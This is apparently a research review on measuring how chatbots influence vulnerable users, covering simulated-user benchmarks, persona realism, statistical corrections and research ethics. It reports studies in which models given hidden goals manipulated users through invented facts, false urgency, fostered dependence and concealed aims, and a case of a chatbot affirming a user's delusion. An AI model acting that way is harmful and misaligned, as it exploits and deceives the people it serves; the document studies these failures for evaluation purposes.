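Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk and xAI's Grok 4 the highest. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also simulated the users, and a model may respond better to messages written in its own style. Repeating the test with a different model as the user would help check this. Each persona was a single written description, so the differences between conditions may partly reflect the wording of those descriptions.

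### Advice that is safe for one person and risky for another

A judge who doesn't know the customer can overlook bad advice. "Shares tend to do best over the long run" is reasonable for a 30-year-old but could be ruinous for a 71-year-old who needs the money next year.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes. They used about 2,700 Reddit posts to produce typical questions about health and personal finance, six on each of eight themes, such as managing debt or buying a home. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, which contained no personal details about the person asking.

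The researchers also recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 characteristics, such as income and debt. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems, for example a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

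| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 for health, about 5 for finance |
| High | 5 | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The study is about vulnerability rather than susceptibility, because the answers were the same in both columns. The two-point drop for highly vulnerable clients means that the judge considered the same advice more dangerous for them, not that the models treated them worse.

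Real users often mention their circumstances, which might let a model adjust its advice. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts in two ways, by asking professionals which were most relevant to safe advice and by asking regular users of language models which they would be most likely to mention. The two groups largely agreed, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts on health questions and 3.75 on finance questions.

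Disclosure helped highly vulnerable clients, whose scores rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between the judge's ratings with and without the full profile. Whether the facts came from the professionals' list or the users' list made no significant difference. People evidently know what is relevant, but five facts may be too few. A model could ask for the rest, but this test stopped after one reply. The test also didn't cover assistants that remember earlier conversations and may know far more about a regular user.

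The size of the drop depends on o3's scores, which nobody compared with scores from human experts. o3 may give low marks to any advice for a poor, sick and isolated person, however good. Researchers could check this by having o3 score an answer that a financial adviser wrote for one of these clients. If that answer also gets a 3, the scores reflect the client's situation more than the advice. Because the highly vulnerable profiles combined several problems, the results also can't be used to tell how much isolation contributed.

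### Models with a hidden goal

The advice in that study was at worst careless. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models exploit people's weaknesses when the models have something to gain. It has 1,000 scenarios, 200 in each of five areas: emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, social issues, purchases and life plans. Each scenario includes a profile of the user's personality and weaknesses. In one, the user is about to retire and wants to invest a pension, but can't accept any loss and knows little about financial products.

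OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o then rated the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum total of 150. The strategies include inventing facts, faking authority, creating false urgency, making the user dependent, and appearing neutral to hide an aim.

Four of the 13 models averaged more than 30 points: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each scored significantly higher than all of the other nine. All four also do well in a public ranking of general ability, so more capable models might tend to manipulate more, though not always. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest ability score of the models tested and wasn't among the high scorers on manipulation.

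The most common strategies were excessive flattery or empathy and two ways of hiding an aim. In the 13,000 conversations, no model flatly denied facts the user had stated or stubbornly defended an error the user had pointed out.

Yue and colleagues then changed the instructions for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for creating dependency fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. When they told it to push for a particular outcome, the scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user barely changed with either instruction.

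Even in the main test, the instructions invited manipulation. Each model received a hidden goal and a list of the user's weaknesses, and had to write a private plan for achieving the goal. The judge read these plans as well as the replies. The scores therefore indicate how readily a model manipulates users when a company, such as the seller of a high-risk fund, gives it a reason to. They don't show how often it would do so unprompted. The comparison between models is still useful because GPT-5.4 received the same kind of instructions as the others.

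The judge was also instructed not to give a zero lightly and to count even one unnecessary sentence of empathy as weak manipulation, so a total of 30 may consist of many faint signs. Its scores correlated at 0.46 with those of human annotators, which means they shared only about a fifth of their variation. Scores from two AI judges in the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues correlated much more closely, at about 0.9, but two models can make the same mistakes.

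Yue and colleagues also tried to measure whether the manipulation worked. The judge rated how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement, and this rating fell sharply as manipulation rose. The correlation between the two was −0.89 when each was averaged by model and area. This is not strong evidence that manipulation works, because the simulated user's instructions told it that it had a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the AI targeted its weaknesses.

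If the simulated user has a 45% chance of wavering each time the model targets its weaknesses, one attempt will make it waver in 45% of conversations, and three attempts will make it waver at least once in 83%. More manipulation would therefore appear to have more effect even if every real person saw through it. The same judge also gave both ratings, which could strengthen the correlation further.

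*CogManip* can't show which people are most at risk either, because the user's profile changes along with the scenario. Yue and colleagues could fix this by giving the same scenario to users with different weaknesses.

### Simulated patients and psychologists who play them

Telling a simulated user to waver 30–60% of the time is a crude substitute for giving it a personality. *EmoAgent* (2025) had earlier tried to give simulated users a psychology by basing each one on a diagram that cognitive therapists use to map a patient's beliefs and reactions. Each simulated patient took standard psychological tests before and after talking to an AI character. This resembles a trial with people, but the second test result is only a language model's prediction of how such a patient would answer.

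*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by modelling how a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. For instance, an anxious patient may avoid talking about his problems, which isolates him and makes him more anxious. *SimAI* represents these effects as a network in which arrows connect thoughts, emotions, behaviours, physical sensations and outside events.

It uses two language models. The Observer reads a short profile and draws the network, adding plausible connections that the profile leaves out. The Actor uses that network to play the patient. Some connections start out hidden and may emerge during the conversation, since patients don't always recognise or report what drives them. To train the Actor, the researchers had the Observer reconstruct the network from the Actor's conversations. The closer the reconstruction was to the original, the higher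 the Actor scored. The profiles came from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each interviewed *SimAI* and three rival simulators for 15 minutes. They gave *SimAI* the highest average rating for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5. One evaluator praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure", when it played a severely depressed patient. It scored 3.87 for staying in role, below the best rival's 4.47. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied behaviour may seem less consistent.

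These ratings show that the patients sound right to professionals but not, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, that the networks match what goes on in real patients. The training also rewarded the Actor for agreeing with its network, not with a person. A tester studying loneliness could draw an arrow from "feels lonely" to "relies on the chatbot" in one teacher's network and leave it out of the other's. The lonely teacher would then probably rely on the chatbot more, but only because the tester had assumed he would.

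Li and colleagues used 42 simulated patients to test how three models behave in long conversations with people at risk of psychosis or other harm. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-4o. The failures included bad practical advice, false claims about what the model could do, and agreement with harmful reasoning.

The scoring method came from Nicholls and colleagues (2026). *SimAI* is meant to complement their approach, expert role-play, in which psychologists play the vulnerable user. Psychologists can draw on their knowledge of real patients, notice when a chatbot's reply would alarm or encourage someone, and change course. But role-play is slow: if each conversation lasted an hour, a psychologist would need about 20 working weeks to repeat the 810 conversations of Weilnhammer and colleagues. Nicholls and colleagues covered five models, according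 to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*.

Psychologists could play a small sample of the personas themselves and compare the chatbots' replies with those the simulated patients received. If the same failures appear, testers can rely on simulation for the remaining personas with more confidence. Li and colleagues report that the failures they found resemble those from expert role-play, and they recommend further comparisons. Like simulation, though, role-play can't measure how a chatbot changes a vulnerable user's beliefs, because a psychologist who pretends to believe in a conspiracy doesn't come to believe in it.

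### Emotional reliance in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI now tests its own models with simulated users. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results for long conversations about mental health, self-harm and *emotional reliance*, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The simulated users try to provoke bad replies and adapt to what the model writes. The table shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance.

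| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% |

The share of bad replies rose from 0.5% to 3.7% between the last two models, though OpenAI notes that the change wasn't statistically significant. If the rise were real, and every reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one bad reply in ten would rise from 5% to 31%. The simulated users were designed to be difficult, however, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. The company said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

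OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), which covers a new voice model, shows a similar disagreement. On difficult recordings from real users, the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 for the old model to 0.82 for the new one, though this drop wasn't significant either. On artificial prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91, which on its own would have suggested a clear improvement.

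The artificial prompts were not full simulated users, and the two sets deliberately covered different risks. OpenAI explains that real users are often more ambiguous and more persistent, and have longer histories with the model. Personas could have the same weakness, because their writers include only the problems they think of. Stamatis and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of safety tests for mental health, whose relationship to real use they call unknown. They therefore examined more than 20,000 real conversations with an AI designed for mental health support. (Stamatis works at the company Slingshot AI.)

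OpenAI has also begun to report results by age. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for users under 18, with stricter standards on emotional reliance and other topics. These tests draw on difficult examples from real use, and GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories. Developers could report results by loneliness in a similar way. The scores for GPT-5.5 Instant combine all the simulated users, but a developer who already runs such conversations could add lonely and contented versions of each persona and publish their results separately with little extra work.

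### From a bad reply to a changed mind

Sometimes a transcript alone is enough to show that a chatbot's response needs fixing. IBTimes UK describes a study with a persona called Lee, who imagined that he had a bond with the chatbot. When Lee asked Gemini 3 Pro to draft a letter explaining his theories to his relatives, it told him that his relatives were "deeply embedded in the script" and would hear only "mental breakdown". A developer should fix that response whether or not a real user would have believed it.

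A chatbot that pressures customers to buy a fund is harder to judge, because the harm depends on whether they move their money. In the example of the two teachers, the chatbot used manipulative tactics in 24% of conversations with the lonely teacher and 12% with the other. Suppose real customers move 1 percentage point more of their savings into the fund after a conversation without such tactics. The table shows the average increase for lonely customers and for others, depending on how they respond to the tactics.

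| How real people respond to the tactics | Lonely customers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| The tactics add nothing, so everyone moves 1 point | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everyone moves 5 points | 1.96 | 1.48 |
| Lonely people move 15 points, others 5 | 4.36 | 1.48 |
| Lonely people move 3 points away from the fund, others 5 towards it | 0.04 | 1.48 |

The persona test would give the same result, 24% and 12%, in all four cases. It measures how the AI tends to behave towards a described person, while the figures in the table also depend on how susceptible real people are. The first and last rows are plausible, given Google DeepMind's results on manipulative cues.

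The missing numbers have to come from trials with real people, unless simulated users turn out to react as people do. A persona test can make such a trial smaller by identifying the tactics that the chatbot uses on lonely customers. Researchers could then randomly assign both lonely people and others to conversations with or without those tactics, rather than wait for the chatbot to use them, which it does in one conversation out of four.

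## Whether simulated users respond as people do

If simulated users changed their minds as real people do, a developer would need far fewer trials with real people. For example, an investment chatbot could pitch its risky fund to a simulated lonely teacher and a simulated contented one, and the developer could measure how much more it persuaded the lonely one. This is plausible because language models already predict many survey answers and experimental results well. But testers need to know how a trait changes a person's response to influence, and a simulation can fail at that even if it does well on easier checks.

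### What a simulation has to get right

Suppose a fifth of the chatbot's customers are lonely, and the chatbot moves them by 9 points and the others by 3. The average is then 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 points. The table compares these customers with three simulations.

| | Lonely customers | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Simulation that ignores loneliness | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
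| Simulation that exaggerates its effect | 17 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Simulation that reverses its effect | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |

A tester who checked only the average would accept all three simulations. One would lead the tester to drop loneliness from the trial, and another would lead the tester to protect the wrong customers.

A simulation also has to reproduce the differences between people within a group. The lonely customers' average of 9 points could come from 10% who move 45 points and 90% who move 5. If every simulated lonely customer moves 9 points, both group averages are correct, but the simulation misses the people who put almost half their savings at risk.

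*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of language models in place of participants and cites several comparisons in which the models' answers varied less than people's. This smaller variation can also lead a tester who uses a simulation to plan a trial to recruit too few people. In an earlier example, a trial needed 784 participants to detect an average effect of 4 points when answers had a standard deviation of 20. If simulated answers had a standard deviation of only 10, the tester would recruit 196 people, a quarter of the number needed.

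Even small errors can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose half the sample is lonely, and a simulation overstates lonely people's response by 1 point and understates everyone else's by 1. The average error is zero, but the simulation overstates the gap between the groups by 2 points. If error is the simulated answer minus the real one, the error in the gap is the average error among lonely people minus the average error among everyone else. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

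### Predicting experiments and individuals

The best evidence for simulation comes from repeating published experiments with language models as the participants. Hullman and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues (2025) did this for 156 randomly selected studies. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) compared predicted and actual effects in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was roughly 0.85 in one of these two projects and 0.5 in the other.

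Both projects also found that models overestimate the size of effects. In the study by Cui and colleagues, models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. If a tester simulated 20 traits, four of which change how people respond to a chatbot, and both percentages applied, the simulation would flag about three of the four real moderators and 13 of the 16 irrelevant traits. The tester would learn almost nothing about which traits to recruit for. This example may understate the simulation's accuracy, because some of the human studies were probably too small to detect real effects. But these figures are for main effects, and there is little reason to expect better results for moderators, which usually have smaller effects.

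The models did worst on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, which are close to the concerns of this kind of testing. When a study involved such topics, their replication rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42%.

Published experiments may also appear in a model's training data, so a successful prediction could partly reflect memorization. A developer wants to know how people will respond to a chatbot that nobody has yet tested on them, and a simulation's record on well-known experiments may overstate how well it predicts those responses. According to a review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions on new scenarios with predictions made by people.

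Another approach is to simulate particular people. A *digital twin* is a language model that predicts one person's answers from what that person has already said. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,000 people from long interviews, and Toubia and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,058 people for a similar project. Both teams adjusted their scores because people don't always give the same answer twice. If someone repeats 80% of their answers two weeks later and their twin matches 68%, the twin scores 68/80, or 85%. Park's twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and Toubia's scored 88% on experiments in behavioural economics.

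Twins may avoid some of the stereotyping that a one-line description invites, because they start from what a person said. But predicting someone's answers is different from predicting how a chatbot will change those answers. If a chatbot changes the minds of 10% of its users, twins that always repeat each person's original opinion will be correct about the other 90%, but will predict that the chatbot has no effect.

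There is some evidence that twins can also reproduce responses to different conditions. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) cites research by Kirk and colleagues on personalised models in which participants and their simulated twins showed similar slopes. It would be useful next to build twins of the people in an influence trial before it starts, and then check whether the difference in how far lonely participants and the others move is the same among their twins.

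### Polite shoppers

Simulated users also have to hold a conversation. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person asked an AI agent for help with four retail tasks, such as returning an order. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated users in this comparison.

The researchers chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The agent had failed the hardest tasks in all five runs with simulated users and completed the easiest in all five. At each level, the researchers took the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users, then averaged these differences. For American participants this *calibration error* was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded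 with simulated users, but with only 39.0% of people on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

For one group in these results, a nearly correct average hid large errors. The six levels are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With white American speakers of Standard American English, it was 50.6%. The averages nearly matched because errors at different levels cancelled out, but the calibration error for this group was 11.7 points.

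Some of the error at the extremes is probably due to chance. If the agent's true success rate with simulated users on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put the task in the hardest group. Rerunning the simulations on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap remains.

This kind of chance variation can't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. For Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent's success rate was 39.4% and the calibration error was 20.3 points. The gap in success between the two dialect groups widened with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The researchers had removed cues about identity from the simulated users' instructions, so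 the study shows which people a default simulated user resembles, but it doesn't test whether a persona with the right age and dialect would do better.

The simulated users were also more polite. They used expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user was the main source of the failure in 62% of the conversations with people and 40% of those with simulated users. Real customers misunderstand instructions or follow only some of them, so an influence test with simulated customers could miss the harm done when someone misreads a warning about a risky fund.

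### Users who check facts

A good simulated user should react when the chatbot changes its behaviour. Huang tested this using real conversations with ChatGPT in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Language models read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. Another language model judged whether the user pushed back in the real and simulated messages, either by doubting or rejecting what the assistant had written or by insisting on their own position.

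The table shows how often users pushed back, counting only those who replied. The Claude models wrote replies for only 200 of the conversations, but the figures for real people in those 200 were almost the same as in the full set.

| User | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6-luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
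| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

GPT-6-luna pushed back at a fairly realistic rate after challenges, but it pushed back about as often after endorsements. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far too often, but its rate did change between challenges and endorsements, somewhat more than people's does. A tester comparing two chatbots would prefer Opus as the simulated user, because a constant excess of pushback cancels out when one chatbot's result is subtracted from the other's.

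As a simulated user, GPT-6-luna responded mostly to whether the assistant was right. It pushed back against 21% of the assistant's challenges that a judge model considered correct and 49% of those the judge considered incorrect. For real people, the figures were 19% and 24%. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken theory about black holes. The real user went on defending the theory, but the simulated user, who was supposed to believe it, explained why it was wrong.

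This could badly distort a test of manipulation. Suppose the investment chatbot invents an audit of the risky fund. A simulated teacher who behaves like GPT-6-luna might question the audit, even if he is supposed to know little about finance, and the tester would conclude the lie doesn't work. A real teacher with the same background might have no reason to doubt the audit. Conversely, the simulated teacher might raise few objections to a pitch that uses true facts to frighten him.

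Huang also tried two remedies. Giving GPT-6-luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but didn't make it respond to the assistant's position. Instructing it to use only the knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, did restore a realistic difference, but mainly by stopping the simulated user from correcting its own position. The model still disputed most of the challenges judged incorrect.

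These results are less certain than they look in the table. Nobody randomly assigned the assistant to agree or disagree, so the conversations with challenges may differ from the others in topic or type of user. Language models also made the judgements, and one alternative judge found almost no gap between GPT-6-luna and real people. GPT-6-luna often answered a challenge with a message like "I meant...", which the judge usually didn't count as pushback. If up to half of these replies were in fact pushback, the gap between GPT-6-luna and people shrinks from 12 points to between 5 and 8. The large differences between simulators are still a good reason to check each one before using it.

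### Personas and stereotypes

A persona's description can make a simulated user less realistic if the model fills it out with stereotypes. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) tested four language models in studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities. It argues that models misportray groups and flatten the differences between their members. According to Hullman and colleagues, when a model answered as a member of a group, its answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expected the group to say than to what the group's own members said.

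The same problem could easily arise with loneliness, although it is not a demographic identity. Much of the writing about lonely old men comes from relatives, novelists and charities. A model that learned from this may play a lonely teacher as grateful for any attention, while many real lonely people are irritable, suspicious or busy. The simulation would then exaggerate effects of loneliness such as the 17-point shift among lonely customers in the earlier table. Flattening would also remove the rare lonely customer who gives the chatbot everything he has.

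Adding details may not solve this, since models also struggle with unexpected combinations of traits. Hullman and colleagues cite research in which models played characters less consistently when an opinion didn't fit the rest of the description, such as a conservative who favours immigration. A model playing a lonely man who distrusts flattery, or a gullible financial expert, might drift towards the stereotype during a long conversation.

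### When the pitch changes the customer

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that can affect even a simulation of the right population. A persona is only a few lines long, so the model has to infer the rest of the person, and it can use the treatment as a clue. It may therefore infer a different person for each treatment. This weakens the apparent advantage of a simulated trial over a randomised one, which is that the tester can give both treatments to the same persona instead of to two similar groups.

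For example, a tester might want to know whether a technical pitch or a simple one leads a 71-year-old man to put more of his savings in a risky fund. In the text that models learn from, people who receive technical pitches are more often experienced investors. The simulated customer may therefore start to answer like an experienced investor when the chatbot discusses bond yields, and like a beginner when it gives the simple pitch. A real customer would have the same investing experience whichever pitch he heard.

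Suppose half of real 71-year-old men are experienced investors. Experienced men put 40% of their savings in the fund whichever pitch they hear, and beginners put in 20%. The real average is 30% with either pitch, so the choice of pitch has no effect. In the simulation, 70% of customers act as experienced investors after the technical pitch, but only 30% do after the simple one. The averages are then:

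- **Technical pitch:** 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34%.
- **Simple pitch:** 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 26%.

The tester would conclude that the technical pitch adds 8 points, when it adds nothing. The same drift can hide a real effect. If the technical pitch made every man invest 8 points less than the simple one did, both simulated averages would be 26%, and the tester would see no difference between the pitches.

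In the notation used by Lin and colleagues, L is the written persona, A is the treatment and X stands for everything about the person, including what the persona leaves out. A real trial averages people's responses over P(X | L), which is the same for both treatments. The simulation averages them over P(X | A, L), which can change with the treatment. This gives

true effect = observed effect − selection bias,

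where the *selection bias* is the part of the difference that comes from comparing different kinds of people. In the first example it is 8 points, so the true effect is 8 − 8 = 0.

Testers can look for this drift by asking the simulated user about something the treatment couldn't have changed, which statisticians call a *negative control*. For example, a pitch can't change whether a customer owned shares ten years ago. If 70% of simulated customers say they did after one pitch and 30% after the other, the pitches have produced different customers. Lin and colleagues measure the gap by adding the absolute differences in the proportion giving each answer and halving the total. Here that is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

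Researchers tested six models in simulated surveys and in conversations about books and films. In the surveys, simulated Americans of a given age and sex read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a question about illegal immigration. In the conversations, an AI agent described a book or film with a positive or negative bias. The researchers also asked the simulated people about their race, citizenship and political party, and whether they had already heard of the book or film. For most models, these answers differed depending on which statement or description the simulated person received, although neither could have changed such facts about a real person.

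Using a more capable model may not solve the problem, because drift comes partly from a model's skill at inferring what a person is like from context. The two oldest and smallest models hardly drifted in the film conversations, but one of them drifted the most in the survey, so the pattern is not consistent.

The proposed remedy is to fill in the missing details that matter and keep them the same for both treatments:

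1. Run both versions of the experiment and ask the simulated user a question about a relevant trait, such as investment experience.
2. Pick one of the answers at random, drawing equally from the two versions, and add it to the persona.
3. Start again with the longer persona and give it both treatments.
4. Repeat with a few more traits at a time until the negative controls differ little between the treatments.

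This reduced drift for many models, though not all, and the estimated effects stabilized after several rounds. In the survey, adding general facts such as income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome helped more. For the investment chatbot, a tester should therefore specify what the customer knows about funds, what he has invested in before and how he feels about risk, rather than rely on a longer list of demographic details.

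Lin and colleagues warn that a simulated experiment can remain biased even after this procedure, because no persona is complete. Adding too many details can also narrow the population until it no longer represents the people the tester cares about. Some questions are also poor controls. For example, a chatbot could change how a man describes his attitude to risk, so a different answer wouldn't prove that he had become someone else.

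A similar problem could affect comparisons between personas. If a tester changes "content with the company he has" to "often feels left out", the model may also simulate the man as poorer, sicker or less educated. The tester would then mistake the effects of those other traits for an effect of loneliness.

### Two tests with manipulation

Shen and colleagues tested whether models can predict how far a conversation will change someone's mind. They gave four models the conversations in PUPPET, the dataset from their experiment on hidden aims, along with each participant's first rating out of 100. Each model then predicted the final rating.

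| Model | Correlation with real change | Average error in predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 1.3 points too low |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 2.8 points too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 2.1 points too high |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.1 points too low |

These correlations are far higher than those Shen and colleagues found for methods of detecting manipulation, but predictions for individuals still have large errors. GPT-4o's typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 (the standard deviation of the real changes) for guessing the average change for everyone.

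The direction of the errors matters if a developer sets a limit on acceptable influence. Suppose the limit is an average change of 5 points and the real change is 4. Llama's average error would raise its estimate to nearly 7, and the chatbot would fail. If the real change were 6, GPT-4o's error would lower its estimate to 4.7, and the chatbot would pass.

Adding participants' demographic details and personality scores didn't consistently help. GPT-4o's correlation fell slightly, from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's rose noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. Questionnaire scores did little to predict who changed their mind in the experiments with people, so they may have given the models little useful information. Including a personality profile in a persona is therefore not enough reason to expect a simulated user to be accurate.

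The task was also easier than simulating a user. The models could read what each participant had written, including objections and signs of agreement, while a model simulating a user has to write those replies from a persona. However, all four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may predict better.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how the tested model behaved with real and simulated people. In the simulated dialogues, a language model played a participant who knew either a lot or a little about the policy under discussion and resisted the assistant's suggestions either strongly or weakly. When the tested model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 30.3% of its replies to people. When it had only a hidden goal, the figures were 22.3% and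 8.8%.

Akbulut and colleagues think the difference probably arose because simulated participants behave differently from real ones. A simulated participant told to keep resisting might well provoke more appeals to fear and guilt. But they also note that they could prompt the tested model more aggressively in the synthetic dialogues because no person would read the replies, so some of the gap may come from the model's instructions. Giving the model identical instructions for both kinds of participant would settle this.

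The simulation was better at comparing the two sets of instructions. Telling the model to manipulate made cues about 2.9 times as common with simulated participants and 3.4 times as common with people. A developer could reasonably use simulated dialogues to check whether a new version of a model manipulates more than the last one, but should not publish the simulated rate as an estimate of what users will encounter.

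### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Researchers can also combine a small human sample with a large simulated one, and use the human answers to remove the simulation's bias. One method is *prediction-powered inference*. For an average, its estimate is

estimate = H − λ × (S₁ − S₂).

H is the average change among the real people in the trial. S₁ is the average change that the simulation predicts for those people, and S₂ is the average change it predicts for a much larger number of simulated people from the same population. The weight λ depends on how useful the predictions are, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

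Suppose 400 real customers move 5.0 points on average after talking to the chatbot. The simulation predicts 7.0 points for those 400 and 7.4 for 10,000 simulated customers, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is then 5.0 − 0.5 × (7.0 − 7.4) = 5.2 points. The simulation overstates the change by 2 points, but this bias is in both S₁ and S₂, so it cancels out. The remaining 0.4-point difference suggests that the 400 recruits were slightly less susceptible than the population, so the method raises the estimate a little. If the simulation's predictions were worthless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be almost the same as the human average.

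The precision gained by adding simulated answers depends on their correlation r with real answers. With a very large simulated sample, n real participants give as much precision as n / (1 − r²) real participants would without the simulation.

| Correlation between simulated and real answers | What 100 real participants are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 114 |
| 0.50 | 133 |
| 0.80 | 278 |

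Adding simulated responses to human data has produced only small gains so far. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the gain was equivalent to at most 1,275 extra human decisions. Another team increased the effective sample size of two social surveys by up to 14%. With a 14% gain, the trial of warm and cold chatbots, which needed 1,120 people, would still need about 980.

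Better models should raise these figures, but probably only up to a limit. People often answer the same question differently on different days, and no simulation can predict random changes.

Even with the correction, a tester still needs data from people who are hard to recruit. To estimate the effect on lonely customers, the tester has to apply the formula to data from real lonely customers in both the chatbot and control groups. A correction calculated from other people could make the estimate worse. For example, if the simulation overstates the response of contented customers by 2 points but understates that of lonely ones by 4, subtracting 2 from both would leave the estimate for lonely customers 6 points too low. The method also assumes that the real and simulated people come from the same population, so it doesn't by itself correct for the absence of very isolated people from the panel.

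Checking a simulation's subgroup effects takes about as many human participants as measuring those effects directly. In the earlier example, detecting a 2-point difference between old and young people took 12,544 participants. A developer that recruited roughly that many to check a simulation would already have measured the difference for that chatbot. The check would be worthwhile only if the simulation stayed accurate for later chatbots, which the developer would have to test with new human samples from time to time.

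A less demanding use is to simulate a trial before running it with people. Simulated participants can reveal confusing instructions and help researchers choose which of fifty pitches to test. Hullman and colleagues cite four simulated experiments that correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two misses were among the smaller effects. Researchers should still test a few of the pitches that simulated users reject, because a simulated user who spots every false claim would keep lies that work on people out of the trial.

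## The ethics of testing influence on vulnerable people

Sabour and colleagues excluded people with health conditions from their test of harmful advice, and Gressel and colleagues screened out people in severe distress. Both teams had good reasons, but the people they excluded could still use chatbots on their own, without anyone monitoring them for distress or explaining afterwards what was false. Excluding vulnerable people from trials leaves their risk unmeasured, yet including them means deliberately exposing them to an influence that may harm them more than it harms others.

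### How research ethics came to question exclusion

A US national commission wrote the Belmont Report in 1979, after the press reported abuses in medical experiments. The report, which the US health department publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, rests on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means doing as much good and as little harm as possible. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

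The commissioners wrote that some people need protection "even to the point of excluding them from activities which may harm them". But they also wrote that avoiding harm "requires learning what is harmful", and that people may face risks while researchers find out. They gave no formula for choosing between protecting people and learning what harms them, but advised that protection should depend on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit.

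Medicine later found that excluding people from research can harm them. Companies used to sell drugs for children that nobody had tested on children, and some of these drugs turned out to be useless or harmful to them. *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), which the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) wrote with the World Health Organization, therefore requires researchers to include children, and adults who can't give informed consent, unless there is a good scientific reason to leave them out. Researchers must also give these participants specific protections.

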